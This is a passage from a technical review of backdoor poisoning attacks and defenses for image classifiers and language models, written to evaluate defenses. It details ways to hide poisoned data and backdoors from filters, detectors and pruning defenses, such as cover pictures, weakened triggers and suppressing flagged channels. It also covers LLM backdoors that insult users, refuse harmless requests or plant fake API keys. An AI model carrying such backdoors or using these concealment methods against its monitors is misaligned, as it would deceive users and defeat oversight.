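Such an attacker can poison the training data with weakened triggers and then attack with the full-strength one. If a weak trigger moves a picture of a car close to the border with "cat", a strong one should move it across. The cover pictures restrain only the network's response to weak triggers, since training never includes the strong one. Weak triggers also help hide the poisoned pictures, because a filter that examines the training data has only the smaller shift to detect.

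Different poisoned pictures also contain different weakened parts or versions of the full trigger. Suppose there are four versions, each shifting the activation by a distance d at right angles to the others. The average shift is then only d/2 long. The extra spread that a spectral filter uses to detect poison grows with the square of the average shift, so it falls to a quarter of what a single trigger would produce. The rest of the poison's spread is divided among several directions, none of which stands out as much. Real triggers won't be arranged this neatly, but scattering the poisoned pictures should have a similar effect.

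### What the filters missed on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues used this plan to build two attacks. Adap-Blend adapts Blend, an older attack that lays a faint image over the whole picture, and Adap-Patch uses small patches. For each attack, they mislabeled 150 pictures, or 0.3% of the training set. They also added 150 cover pictures for Adap-Blend and 300 for Adap-Patch. The results below are averages of three runs on ResNet-20, a small network.

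| Attack | ASR without a defense | Poison removed by SPECTRE | ASR after removal and retraining | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 100% | 0.8% | 0.474 |
| Blend | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% | 0.261 |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 100% | 1.7% | 0.287 |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0.107 |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 0% | 94.8% | 0.086 |

Here the silhouette score measures how far apart the clean and poisoned pictures in the target class are, given the true division between them. For each picture, let a be its average distance to the other pictures in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other group. The picture's score is

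s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the silhouette score is the average over all pictures. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and it is near 0 when they overlap. It can be negative if pictures are on average closer to the other group than to their own.

The other filters did poorly too. Spectral signatures removed 13.3% of Adap-Blend's poison and 10.0% of Adap-Patch's, while activation clustering and SCAn removed none of either. But activation clustering and SCAn also removed none of ordinary Blend's poison at such a low dose, and spectral signatures left Blend with an ASR of 58.6%. The best evidence that the new attacks hide something is that they also defeated SPECTRE, the only one of the four filters that nearly eliminated every non-adaptive attack tested. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that both attacks also evade TED, a later detector that looks for separation in topological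 structure.

Adap-Patch and BadNets are hard to compare directly because they use different patches. Qi and colleagues therefore ran the Adap-Patch triggers without cover pictures. SPECTRE then removed 94.7% of the poison and SCAn removed 92.0%, so the choice of patches doesn't explain the result.

### Which parts of the attack matter

Neither the cover pictures nor the modified triggers were enough alone to survive SPECTRE. Without cover pictures, Adap-Blend had an ASR of 89.0%, but SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison, and the retrained model's ASR was 9.1%. When the attack used cover pictures with an ordinary fixed trigger, SPECTRE removed only 28.0% of the poison. The ASR after retraining was still only 32.5%, partly because the backdoor was weak to begin with.

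Using less poison was not a substitute for these changes either. SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of the poison from an ordinary Blend attack that used only 50 mislabeled pictures.

Cover pictures also helped M-Way, an attack originally designed for models that many parties train together. M-Way adds scattered pixels as triggers and uses only some of them in each training picture. With cover pictures, SPECTRE removed 10.0% of the poison instead of 64.0%, and the ASR after retraining rose from 2.4% to 62.5%. When no defense was used, cover pictures lowered the ASR from 87.7% to 73.8%, a loss similar to Adap-Blend's.

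### What concealment costs

Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed in any of these tests. The cost is in the backdoor itself. More cover pictures hide Adap-Blend better but make it work less often, as this comparison with a constant 150 mislabeled pictures shows:

| Cover pictures | ASR without a defense | Poison removed by SPECTRE | ASR after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
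| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

With 200 cover pictures, the ASR was higher after the defense than before it. SPECTRE had removed no poison, so the increase is most likely random variation between training runs, and differences of a few percentage points in the table mean little. The table still clearly shows that an attacker who expects SPECTRE benefits from accepting a lower ASR without the defense, up to a point, because the backdoor that survives is much stronger.

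The amount of poison also matters, and Adap-Blend's useful range on CIFAR-10 seems fairly narrow, around 100 to 200 mislabeled pictures. With 50 mislabeled pictures and 50 cover pictures, its ASR was only 18.1%, whereas ordinary Blend reached 69.7% with the same number of mislabeled pictures. With 100 mislabeled pictures, Adap-Blend reached 58.2%. When Qi and colleagues used 1,000 and increased the cover pictures in proportion, concealment weakened considerably. They think so many examples make the trigger's pattern statistically hard to miss, so the network learns a strong signal for it despite the cover pictures.

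The poison was also less well hidden outside the main test. Spectral signatures removed 59.3% of Adap-Blend's poison and 53.3% of Adap-Patch's when the victim trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10. On the traffic signs, the figures were 43.0% and 74.4%. But SPECTRE removed none of either attack's poison in these settings. The attacks' design only partly explains the traffic sign result, since SPECTRE also missed all of ordinary Blend's poison there, though it caught all of BadNets'.

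### Hidden from clustering, but still separable

A flat boundary may separate the two groups even when their silhouette score is low. The score uses overall distance, so ordinary variation in all the other directions can mask a gap in one direction.

Suppose the activations have 64 dimensions, as in the last hidden layer of ResNet-20, and those of clean pictures vary independently with a standard deviation of one in each dimension. Those of poisoned pictures vary the same way but are shifted by four standard deviations along a single dimension. Two pictures from the same group are typically about √128 ≈ 11.3 apart, and two from different groups about √144 = 12 apart. The silhouette score is therefore about 0.7/12, or 0.06, lower than for either adaptive attack. Yet a threshold halfway between the groups along the shifted dimension would sort about 98% of the pictures correctly.

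Qi and colleagues tested whether clean and poisoned activations could still be told apart. They used the true labels to train a linear classifier, a support vector machine, to separate the two groups, then plotted each picture's distance from the boundary. The groups were much closer together for the adaptive attacks than for ordinary ones, but their distributions still differed. Part of that difference may be overfitting, because Qi and colleagues appear to have plotted the same pictures they used to fit the boundary. They also don't give an error rate. They concluded that poisoning alone had not made the two groups indistinguishable, but left open whether it could.

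So the attacks defeat the latent separability assumption, which requires distinct groups that a defender can find without labels. They don't establish the much stronger claim that the activations are linearly inseparable. The difference matters when a defender already knows the trigger, because that defender can produce labeled examples instead of finding them by clustering.

Those examples would probably also be easier to separate than the ones in the training data, because they would contain the full-strength trigger. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) supports this. It measured the distance between activations for clean and triggered test pictures, after projecting them onto directions that help the network tell classes apart. On CIFAR-10 with 0.3% poison, the distance was 2.10 for Adap-Blend and 2.08 for ordinary Blend, even though Adap-Blend's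 silhouette score on the training data was only about half of ordinary Blend's. The distance was 1.91 for Adap-Patch and 2.54 for BadNets.

Some of this distance may simply result from the backdoor working, since a successful trigger has to change the class scores. Even so, Adap-Blend seems to hide mainly the poisoned training images. It gives much less reason to expect that a monitor on the finished model would fail.

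Training data can be misleading, as another attack in the same study shows. Narcissus adds an optimized pattern only to pictures that already belong to the target class, so it never changes a label. Because its poisoned training pictures are real members of that class, they can be expected to resemble the clean ones. On CIFAR-10 with 0.3% poison, its silhouette score was −0.007 and its ASR was 98.9%, which looks better than either adaptive attack. But when the trigger appeared on test pictures, the distance was 1.90, about the same as for Adap-Patch.

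### Do the results hold up?

Attackers who only poison the data can mostly do the same on CIFAR-10. Tajalli and colleagues used a larger network, ResNet18, and found silhouette scores of 0.149 for Adap-Blend and 0.050 for Adap-Patch, compared with 0.276 for Blend. A lower score means the poisoned images are harder to distinguish from clean ones. The two adaptive attacks also had high success rates, at 87.9% and 92.2%. With 5% poison, however, their success rates fell to 53.9% and 30.1%, and their silhouette scores rose to 0.231 and 0.254.

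Adap-Patch failed on other datasets at 0.3% poison, with an ASR below 3% on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette. Its silhouette score was still low on two of the three, but as Tajalli and colleagues warn, a backdoor that the network never learned leaves little trace to detect. The failure may be due to tuning, since Qi and colleagues had reached an ASR of 85.7% on Imagenette with more poison and more visible patches. But having to tune the attack for each dataset is a disadvantage for an attacker who doesn't control training, because they may not know exactly what the victim will train or on how much data.

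Adap-Blend transferred better. With 0.3% poison, its ASR was about 82% on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet and 54.4% on Imagenette, and its silhouette score was lower than Blend's on all three. More poison raised its ASR on these datasets, to between 90.6% and 96.4% at 5%, so the drop on CIFAR-10 is not a general rule. Comparisons at 5% are awkward, though, because in CIFAR-100, for example, the mislabeled pictures would outnumber the 500 real ones in the target class. Tajalli and colleagues also trained each of these models only once.

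An earlier rerun is harder to reconcile with the original results. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023), spectral signatures reduced Adap-Blend's ASR on ResNet18 from 64.5–69.2% to 4.8–7.3%, and activation clustering reduced it to 10.2–23.5%. Qi and colleagues had found ASRs of 62.0% and 76.0% after the same two defenses. SCAn failed in both studies. The cause of the disagreement isn't clear, but the filters' results depend on their thresholds, the defender's estimate of how much of the data is poisoned, and the network.

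The undefended ASR also varies considerably. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), whose newer detector catches Adap-Blend, reports 90.6% on CIFAR-10, 14 points above the original figure. It is unwise to treat any of these numbers as a fixed property of the attack.

### Attacks that need only a handful of pictures

Two attacks reduce the amount of poison instead of scattering it. *Poison in the Well* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ShadowPrint, and *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a related attack called Eminence. Both optimize the trigger on a substitute model before poisoning any data, so that all pictures containing the trigger produce similar activations. Eminence aims for a sparsely populated region between classes, where a few mislabeled examples can move the boundary a long way.

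With 0.01% poison (five pictures in CIFAR-10), Eminence had an ASR above 99% in every test that used mislabeled pictures and convolutional networks, including those in which the substitute model differed from the victim's. By its authors' estimate, Adap-Patch needs 0.3% poison to exceed 90%. At the 0.01% dose, Eminence still lowered clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by 2.2 to 7.6 percentage points.

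The poisoned pictures here form a tight group, nearly the opposite of Adap-Blend's scattered one. A group of only five may still be hard to find. In CIFAR-10, five pictures would make up about 0.1% of the target class. At that share, the guarantee for spectral signatures requires a gap of about 77 standard deviations, compared with 11 for 5% poison. The guarantee is conservative, so a filter might succeed with a much smaller gap.

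Neither paper tests that. Both report that their attacks largely evade Beatrix, a detector that looks for unusual correlations between activations, but neither tests against spectral signatures, activation clustering or SPECTRE. Having few poisoned examples would in any case only help hide them in the training data. A defender who obtained the trigger could produce thousands of triggered inputs, and their activations are so similar that nearly all of them would be close to the average.

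## Which defenses still work when the activations overlap?

Several newer defenses catch Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, poisoning attacks that evaded older filters, and some do so with few false alarms. Even when the activations overlap, the attacker still has to make the model misclassify inputs that contain the trigger, such as labeling a car as a cat. The newer defenses look for side effects of that change rather than for two clusters of activations. Much less is known about attackers who plan for the new defenses. Xu and colleagues trained a backdoor against the quantity that one pruning defense measures, and the backdoor survived, but the other results come from easier tests.

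### Poison that survives wrong labels

Confusion training, which Qi and colleagues published in 2023, filters training data. It relies on the fact that an ordinary trigger works without help from the rest of the picture:

1. The defender takes some clean pictures and gives them random labels.
2. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and these mislabeled pictures together.
3. The random labels keep contradicting the link between, say, a cat's ears and the label "cat", so the network learns the real task badly. None of the mislabeled pictures contains the trigger, so nothing contradicts the link between the trigger and the target class.
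4. The defender flags every picture in the suspect data whose label the network still predicts correctly.

Xu and colleagues tested this defense on CIFAR-10 with five amounts of poison, from 0.3% to 5% of the training data. It caught every BadNets picture at all five amounts. With 1% poison, it also caught 99% of Adap-Patch's pictures and flagged only 1.2% of the clean ones. At 0.3%, the amount used in Adap-Patch's original tests, it caught 86 of 150 and flagged 7.7% of the clean pictures. SPECTRE did much worse in those original tests, removing none of the poisoned pictures. But 64 poisoned pictures remain after filtering with the new defense, and Xu and colleagues don't report whether a network retrained on the filtered data would learn the backdoor.

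Confusion training did worse against Xu and colleagues' own attack, Grond. Grond's trigger is faint noise, optimized on a separate model so that adding it to any picture makes that model predict the target class. The attacker adds the noise only to pictures that already belong to that class and doesn't change their labels. The noise therefore resembles the features that networks use to recognize the class, and confusion training's random labels break the link between the noise and the class as well as the link between the real features and the class.

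Confusion training still caught all but one of Grond's 2,500 poisoned images at a 5% poison rate, when half of the target class contained the trigger. At lower rates it caught only 9% to 42% of the poisoned images and flagged 13% to 15% of the clean ones. At 2.5%, deleting the same number of images at random would have removed more of the poison. Grond was not designed to evade confusion training, so these failures count more against the defense than failures against a tailored attack would.

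### The route through the layers

A car with the trigger may end up among the cats in the last hidden layer, but it probably didn't start there. TED, a 2024 detector, uses this to monitor the inputs to a finished model. At each layer, it sorts a set of clean reference pictures by their distance from the new input's activation. It then records the rank of the nearest picture from the class that the model predicts. For a real cat, another cat is usually near the top of the list. For a car with the trigger, the nearest pictures in earlier layers may be other cars, and the first cat may be far down. The ranks from all the layers form a list,

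[K₁(x), K₂(x), …, K_N(x)],

and TED flags inputs whose lists look unusual. An attacker who hides the trigger at one layer can still leave a trace at another, as Xia and colleagues found. *TED++* (2025), a successor, contrasts TED with methods that compute distances at only a few layers.

The original TED uses one outlier detector for all classes, so it accepts any list that would be normal for some class. *TED-LaST*, from the same group, trains a separate detector for each predicted class and gives more weight to layers where that class is well separated from the others. It needs about 200 correctly labeled clean pictures per class.

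The precision and F1 scores in *TED-LaST* imply that the original TED caught about 57% of Adap-Blend's triggered inputs and 70% of Adap-Patch's on CIFAR-10. The new version caught 93% and 91% on CIFAR-10, and 97% and nearly 100% on traffic signs. It flagged about 4% to 6% of clean inputs, close to the researchers' 5% target. That may be too many for a monitor. If one input in 1,000 contains the trigger, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 50 false alarms for every triggered input.

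The researchers also tried to beat TED with new combinations of poisoning methods. They used cover pictures, partial triggers, and a trigger whose target class depends on the original class or on the trigger's strength. On CIFAR-10, TED-LaST did worst against partial triggers combined with these changing targets. It still caught about 80% of the triggered inputs, while TED caught 44%.

These attackers could only poison data, and none optimized against the ranks. An attacker who controls training might exploit the layer weights, which range from 0, for the layer where a class is most mixed with the others, to 1, for the layer where it is most distinct. A backdoor that turned the car into a cat within a low-weight layer would leave little for the detector to find. It is unclear whether a network can make that change so early.

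### Which activation controls the answer

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, examine finished models before anyone uses them, without any training data or suspicious inputs. Their method measures how strongly one activation controls the output when mixed with another. They cut the network at a middle layer and take two activations, v_b and v_k, which the rest of the network assigns to classes b and k. The relative competition score is the smallest β for which the network assigns the mixture

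(1 − β)v_b + βv_k

to class k. A high score means that v_b is hard to override. Suppose the rest of the network is linear, v_b puts "cat" 3 points ahead of "car", and v_k puts "car" 1 point ahead of "cat". The mixture then needs to be 75% v_k before the answer changes, however close together the two activations are.

Zhang and colleagues first computed the scores with real triggered pictures on CIFAR-10. The target class averaged about 0.5 in a clean model and 0.65 with an ordinary patch trigger, which overrides almost everything. With Adap-Patch it averaged only 0.35, probably because the cover pictures keep the trigger's signal weak, which makes the triggered activations unusually easy to override. BARBIE therefore treats both high and low scores as suspicious.

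A real defender has no triggered pictures, so BARBIE constructs activations from the model itself:

1. For each class, it searches for an activation that the rest of the network confidently assigns to that class.
2. It searches for another that also pushes the scores of all other classes down, which is meant to exaggerate whatever the backdoor has added to the target class.
3. It computes the competition score for every pair of classes, mixing activations from the two searches.
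4. It compares the scores, their averages and their spread with the ranges found in known clean models.

The second search matters a great deal. Without it, average detection on CIFAR-10 was only 41%.

On four datasets, with 200 backdoored models per attack on each, BARBIE caught all the Adap-Blend models and at least 99.6% of the Adap-Patch models. It flagged 0.3% to 3.7% of clean models. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, it caught every model with either attack and flagged a little over 5% of clean models.

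The weakness of this defense is that it needs a supply of clean models. The tests used 60 per dataset, with the same architecture and training data as the suspect model. Someone who can train 60 such models has little reason to download one, though Zhang and colleagues argue that a model-sharing platform could obtain them. When they used clean models trained on similar datasets instead, average detection over the non-adaptive attacks fell to between 79% and 95%.

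Zhang and colleagues also designed two attacks against BARBIE. One penalizes the squared distance between triggered activations and those of target-class pictures, and the other spreads the triggered activations apart. BARBIE caught at least 99.7% of the models in both cases, but neither attack included the competition score itself in its training loss. The distance penalty is also weaker than it looks, because minimizing the squared distance to randomly chosen target-class pictures pulls every triggered activation toward the class average. The triggered activations then form a tight group without the natural spread of the class.

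BARBIE was less effective against DRUPE, an existing attack that shrinks a version of the Wasserstein distance between triggered and clean activations. DRUPE backdoors an encoder trained without labels, to which the victim adds a classifier. BARBIE detected 74% and 86% of these models on two tasks, with false-alarm rates of about 6%. It detected 98% and 99% for a similar attack without the distance penalty. Matching the distributions therefore seems to make backdoors harder for BARBIE to detect as well, even though nobody designed DRUPE to evade it.

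### Traces in the weights

Even a backdoor that is well hidden in the activations has to be implemented in the weights. Xu and colleagues used the exact trigger to find the neurons responsible, which is harder for a defender who doesn't have it. At a 5% poisoning rate, Adap-Blend had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.7% on CIFAR-10. Three practical pruning methods left it at 95.5%, 67.7% and 99.6%. A fourth lowered it to 1.6% but also lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 78.6%.

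Some kinds of fine-tuning worked better. Feature shift tuning, which retrains a model on clean data while pushing its features away from the old ones, left an ASR of 1.2% and an accuracy of 90.9%. FT-SAM, which limits unusually large weights, left an ASR of 22.4%. Plain fine-tuning hardly helped, leaving an ASR of 98.7%.

To choose which neurons to suppress while training Grond, the attacker computes a value σ_k for each channel k (a group of weights that produces one feature map). This is an upper bound on how much the channel's output can change when its input changes. This measure comes from channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP), a defense that deletes channels with unusually high values. After each pass through the training data, Grond replaces a channel's weights with the layer's average if

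σ_k > mean(σ) + u · std(σ),

where u is a fixed threshold.

This suppression defeats CLP. CLP reduced the ASR from 98.6% to 4.0% when Grond used only its trigger, but with suppression added, the ASR was still 87.9% after CLP. Suppression also protected the backdoor against defenses that use other criteria. Across nine pruning and fine-tuning methods and three amounts of poison, Grond's ASR on CIFAR-10 never fell below 76.9%. None of the five scanners that look for backdoors in finished models flagged more than 5 of 20 Grond models at any amount of poison.

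Xu and colleagues let the defender adapt as well. Besides the pruning test with the exact trigger, they added random noise to the model's normalization layers. The strongest noise lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 84.3%, but the attack success rate was still 99.7%. Both countermeasures are simple, and a defender who studied Grond for longer might find a better one.

### Reconstructing the trigger's effect

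Another way to remove a backdoor is to work out what the trigger does to the activations without ever seeing it. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, do this at the last hidden layer. What they call the trigger-activated change is the difference-in-means vector between triggered and clean inputs. To estimate it, they assume that a backdoor makes the target class unusually easy to reach:

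1. For each class k, find the shortest vector s_k that makes the model assign every clean picture to k when added to the picture's activation.
2. Compare the lengths of these vectors. If one is unusually short, treat its class as the target.
3. Fine-tune the model on clean pictures so that it gives the correct label both with and without that vector added.

In symbols, the search in step 1 minimizes ½‖s_k‖² subject to

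(w_k − w_j)·(h_i + s_k) ≥ 0

for every other class j and every clean activation h_i, where w_j is the output layer's weight vector for class j. This is a standard convex problem that a solver can handle exactly. The solution is always a combination of the differences w_k − w_j, so the method recovers only the part of the trigger's effect that the output layer uses.

Iwahana and colleagues gave the defender 5% of the training data. The method correctly identified the target class for all six attacks on all three datasets. It reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from above 98% to 2.4% on CIFAR-10, 2.4% on traffic signs and 0.4% on TinyImageNet. Accuracy fell by 1.5, 0.3 and 3.3 percentage points, respectively. FT-SAM did slightly better on CIFAR-10 but left an average ASR of 34% on traffic signs.

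However, all six were standard attacks that weren't designed to make activations overlap. Iwahana and colleagues don't test Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch, Grond, or Tan and Shokri's attack, though they cite the last two. One of the six varies its trigger from picture to picture, and the method still reduced its ASR to 0.4% on CIFAR-10. But different triggers can cause the same shift in activation, so this doesn't show what would happen if the shifts varied. The fine-tuning protects the model against one vector, and a backdoor that moved different pictures in different directions might survive. An attacker who controls training could also penalize the model whenever the target's vector became unusually short.

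### Robustness or success against earlier attacks?

| Defense | Adaptive attacks tested | Result | Cost | Did the attacker adapt to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | Adap-Patch, Grond | Caught 57–99% of Adap-Patch's poison and 9–42% of Grond's at doses below 5% | Flagged up to 8% of clean pictures with Adap-Patch, 13–15% with Grond | No |
| TED-LaST | Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch, new combinations | Caught 91–100% of inputs for the two named attacks, about 80% in the worst combination | Flagged about 4–6% of clean inputs in the tests of the two named attacks | Only to the original TED |
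| BARBIE | Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch, DRUPE, two new attacks | Caught 74–86% of DRUPE models and over 99% of the others | Flagged 0.3–6% of clean models | Partly, without using the score |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | Adap-Blend, Grond | Left an ASR of 1–99.6% for Adap-Blend and 77–99.9% for Grond | Up to 14 points of accuracy for Adap-Blend, 6 for Grond | Yes, with Grond |
| Reconstruction of the trigger's effect | None | Left an average ASR of 0.4–2.4% for standard attacks | 0.3–3.3 points of accuracy | No |

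Catching the 2022 attacks Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch mainly shows that a defense doesn't share the older filters' weakness. BARBIE's result is somewhat stronger because its detection limits come only from clean models and the same limits worked for many kinds of attack. Its results against two purpose-built attacks add some evidence of robustness, but the DRUPE result is evidence against it.

The obvious next test is to add the new measures to the attacker's training loss. This looks feasible for BARBIE's score, since ordinary and adaptive backdoors fall on opposite sides of the clean value and an attacker could aim for that value. It may be harder for TED-LaST, because ranks change in jumps and the attacker would need a smooth substitute. A simpler test would be to run both detectors on Grond, an attack that neither paper tested.

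## How well does directional ablation remove ordinary backdoors?

Directional ablation removes most ordinary backdoors almost completely if the defender knows the trigger. The best evidence comes from two 2026 studies, one of language models and one of image classifiers. In both, ablation cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from more than 97% to less than 7%, with little loss of accuracy. It worked less well on backdoors that make a language model refuse harmless requests, and largely failed against one kind of image trigger on one dataset.

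### Editing a language model layer by layer

Kim and colleagues tested their method, NEEDLE, on two small open chat models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. They fine-tuned the models on poisoned data to plant three behaviors: replying "You are stupid!", refusing harmless requests, and inserting a fake API key (a password that programs use) into code. They paired each behavior with two separate triggers, the made-up word "BadMagic" and a line giving the current year, to make six backdoored versions of each model.

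NEEDLE removes a backdoor in five steps:

1. Take 100 ordinary prompts and make a copy of each with the trigger added. At every layer, compute the difference in means between the activations over the model's responses to the two sets.
2. Remove the part of this difference that lies along the average ordinary activation. Scale what remains to length 1 and call it b.
3. Find four directions that the model uses when it refuses harmful requests.
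4. Edit the matrices that write to the residual stream, starting at layer 12 and ending at layer 34, so that they no longer write along b but still write the same amounts along the four refusal directions.
5. After editing each layer, adjust its MLP output matrix to undo any change in refusal that the earlier edits have caused.

The second step reduces the damage to ordinary activations. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average clean activation was (2, 1), the trigger shifted it by (3, 4) on average, and plain ablation moved the clean average to (0.8, −0.6). NEEDLE would first subtract (4, 2), the part of the shift parallel to (2, 1), leaving (−1, 2). The clean average has no component along that direction, so ablating it leaves the clean average at (2, 1). The triggered average moves from (5, 5) to (6, 3), which has the same direction as the clean average but three times the length.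 The difference in length should matter less than a difference in direction would, because these models rescale the residual stream before each component uses it. Individual clean activations can still change, since only their average is guaranteed to have no component along the ablated direction.

Ablating the backdoor direction can also weaken refusal because the two overlap. Kim and colleagues tried plain ablation on the "BadMagic" insult backdoor and reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 5.5% on Gemma and 2.5% on Qwen, but the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response rose by 14.0 and 12.8 percentage points. When they protected the refusal directions, the attack success rate was 3.0% and 2.0%, and harmful responses rose by only 5.8 and 4.0 points. Plain ablation was enough to remove this backdoor, and the rest of the method mainly limits the side effects.

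To protect refusal, let the columns of R be the four refusal directions. The part of b at right angles to all of them is

u = (I − RRᵀ)b,

and NEEDLE replaces each matrix W with

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖².

The edited matrix writes nothing along b, because bᵀu = ‖u‖². Its output along the refusal directions stays the same, because u is orthogonal to them. But the edit grows as u shrinks. If the cosine similarity between b and the refusal subspace is 0.86, u has a length of about 0.51, and the edit is about twice as large as in plain ablation.

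The result also depends heavily on which tokens are used in the first step. When Kim and colleagues estimated the direction from the last token of the prompt, plain ablation left Gemma's ASR at 100%. The ASR was 78.5% when they used the first token of the response and 5.5% when they used all the response tokens. So when ablation fails, the reason may be that the defender estimated the direction from the wrong tokens.

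### Results on language models

On Gemma, the six backdoors had an average ASR of 99.50% before NEEDLE's edit and 1.67% after it. On Qwen, the average fell from 99.08% to 5.00%. Average scores on general benchmarks fell by only 0.5% and 0.7% of their original values, respectively. The table compares NEEDLE's ASRs with those of a simple alternative that also requires the trigger. In that method, the defender inserts the trigger into 100 ordinary prompts and fine-tunes the model to answer them normally.

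| Planted behavior | Trigger | Gemma, NEEDLE | Gemma, fine-tuning | Qwen, NEEDLE | Qwen, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | "BadMagic" | 3.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Insult | Year | 0.5% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Refusal | "BadMagic" | 0% | 0.5% | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusal | Year | 6.5% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| API key | "BadMagic" | 0% | 84.0% | 0% | 85.5% |
| API key | Year | 0% | 91.5% | 0% | 90.0% |

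NEEDLE's better average comes almost entirely from the API-key backdoors. Fine-tuning probably failed on those because its 100 examples were general instructions, while the backdoor appears only when the user asks for code. On the other two behaviors, fine-tuning usually left a lower ASR than NEEDLE did. But it changed the models' predictions on ordinary prompts much more, and models with refusal backdoors gave more harmful responses after fine-tuning than after NEEDLE.

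NEEDLE also worked on the larger Gemma-3-12B, where it reduced the ASR of an insult backdoor from 100% to 0.5%. When Kim and colleagues planted the insult backdoor by training all the weights of the two smaller models, NEEDLE reduced the ASR to 5.0% and 2.0%. Most of the experiments instead used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, so this result is evidence that the backdoors weren't confined to one direction just because of LoRA.

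It is less clear what the edit deletes. It may work partly by making the planted response harder to produce, and not only by making the model insensitive to the trigger. Kim and colleagues translated the directions into words by estimating how each one affects the model's output. The insult directions gave "stupid" and "idiot", and the API-key directions gave "KEY" and "SECRET". A few fragments of the trigger, such as "MAGIC", also appeared. This mixture makes sense because, for these two behaviors, the method compares activations from responses with and without the planted text.

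### Why targeted refusal is harder

The worst result, 15.5%, was for a backdoor that makes Qwen refuse harmless requests. The scoring method doesn't explain this result. Kim and colleagues counted any response containing a phrase such as "sorry" or "I do not" as a successful attack, but after the edit only 0.5% of Qwen's responses to untriggered prompts contained such a phrase.

One difficulty is estimating the direction. Comparing triggered and untriggered responses here would mean comparing refusals with ordinary answers, so the difference would mostly measure refusal in general. Kim and colleagues avoided this by running the model on the same ordinary answer twice, once after the plain prompt and once after the triggered prompt, and comparing the activations. The remaining difference has to come from the trigger, but by their measure of how strongly the trigger shifts the average activation,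 it was roughly 100 to 10,000 times weaker than for the insult backdoor.

The other difficulty is that NEEDLE is designed to delete the backdoor while preserving refusal, and the targeted-refusal backdoor is itself a refusal. On Qwen, the cosine similarity between the backdoor direction and the refusal subspace was 0.86 for targeted refusal and 0.17 for the API key backdoor. On Gemma, the similarities were 0.62 and 0.19. Qwen had the greater overlap for targeted refusal and also the higher ASR after the edit. This is what one would expect if protecting refusal also protects part of the backdoor, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

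### Vision transformers

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) tested plain weight orthogonalization on image classifiers. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and processes them as tokens, along with an extra token that collects the information used to classify it. The researchers downloaded backdoored models from a public collection and averaged their results over the 33 with an ASR of at least 90%. The triggers included small patches, faint overlays and subtle distortions that differ from picture to picture.

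For each model, they averaged the paired differences at every layer and chose the layer where adding and subtracting the average began to affect the backdoor most sharply. They then removed that layer's direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. This is a cruder edit than NEEDLE, which uses a separate direction for each layer.

| Dataset | Models | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
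|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% |

The exception was the blended attack, which uses a faint overlay, on CIFAR-100. At a 5% poisoning rate, its ASR fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%. At least one other blended model must also have kept an ASR above 50%, because the CIFAR-100 average was 15.9% even though every other attack ended below 5%.

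This trigger may have survived the edit because it looks different in every patch. Karayalçin and colleagues note that a model has to detect different features in different parts of the image to recognize it, and one direction may not capture them all. But the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10 did not survive the edit, so the trigger's appearance can't be the whole explanation.

Triggers that vary from image to image caused no such problem, presumably because they still shifted the activations in much the same direction. An attacker who wants a backdoor to survive ablation therefore needs the direction of that shift to vary, and varying the pixels doesn't guarantee that.

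### Ablation compared with steering

Steering adds or subtracts a fixed vector from the activations while the model runs. Karayalçin and colleagues used it on the same 33 models. When they subtracted the backdoor vector from every token at one layer, the models classified 53.8% of triggered pictures correctly, compared with 64.7% after weight orthogonalization. When they subtracted it only from the token that collects information about the whole picture, the models classified 21.3% correctly.

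This may be partly because steering subtracts the same amount from every picture's activation. Suppose the trigger moves one picture's activation by 3 units along the backdoor direction and another's by 7. Subtracting the average of 5 leaves them 2 units off in opposite directions, while ablation removes the whole component from both. Steering at one layer also lets later layers reintroduce the signal. The comparison is somewhat unfair to steering, though, because the researchers did not tune its strength or apply it at several layers.

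Steering can also test whether the direction is enough to cause the behavior without the trigger, which ablation can't. Adding the vector to every token made the models assign 93.7% of clean pictures to the attacker's target class. Together with the ablation results, this is strong evidence that the direction carries the backdoor in most of these models and isn't just correlated with it.

Even after orthogonalization, accuracy on triggered pictures was well below the 82.0% accuracy on clean ones. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of this gap to the trigger distorting the picture, which would make it harder to classify even for a model with no backdoor.

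### Other inputs that activate the same behavior

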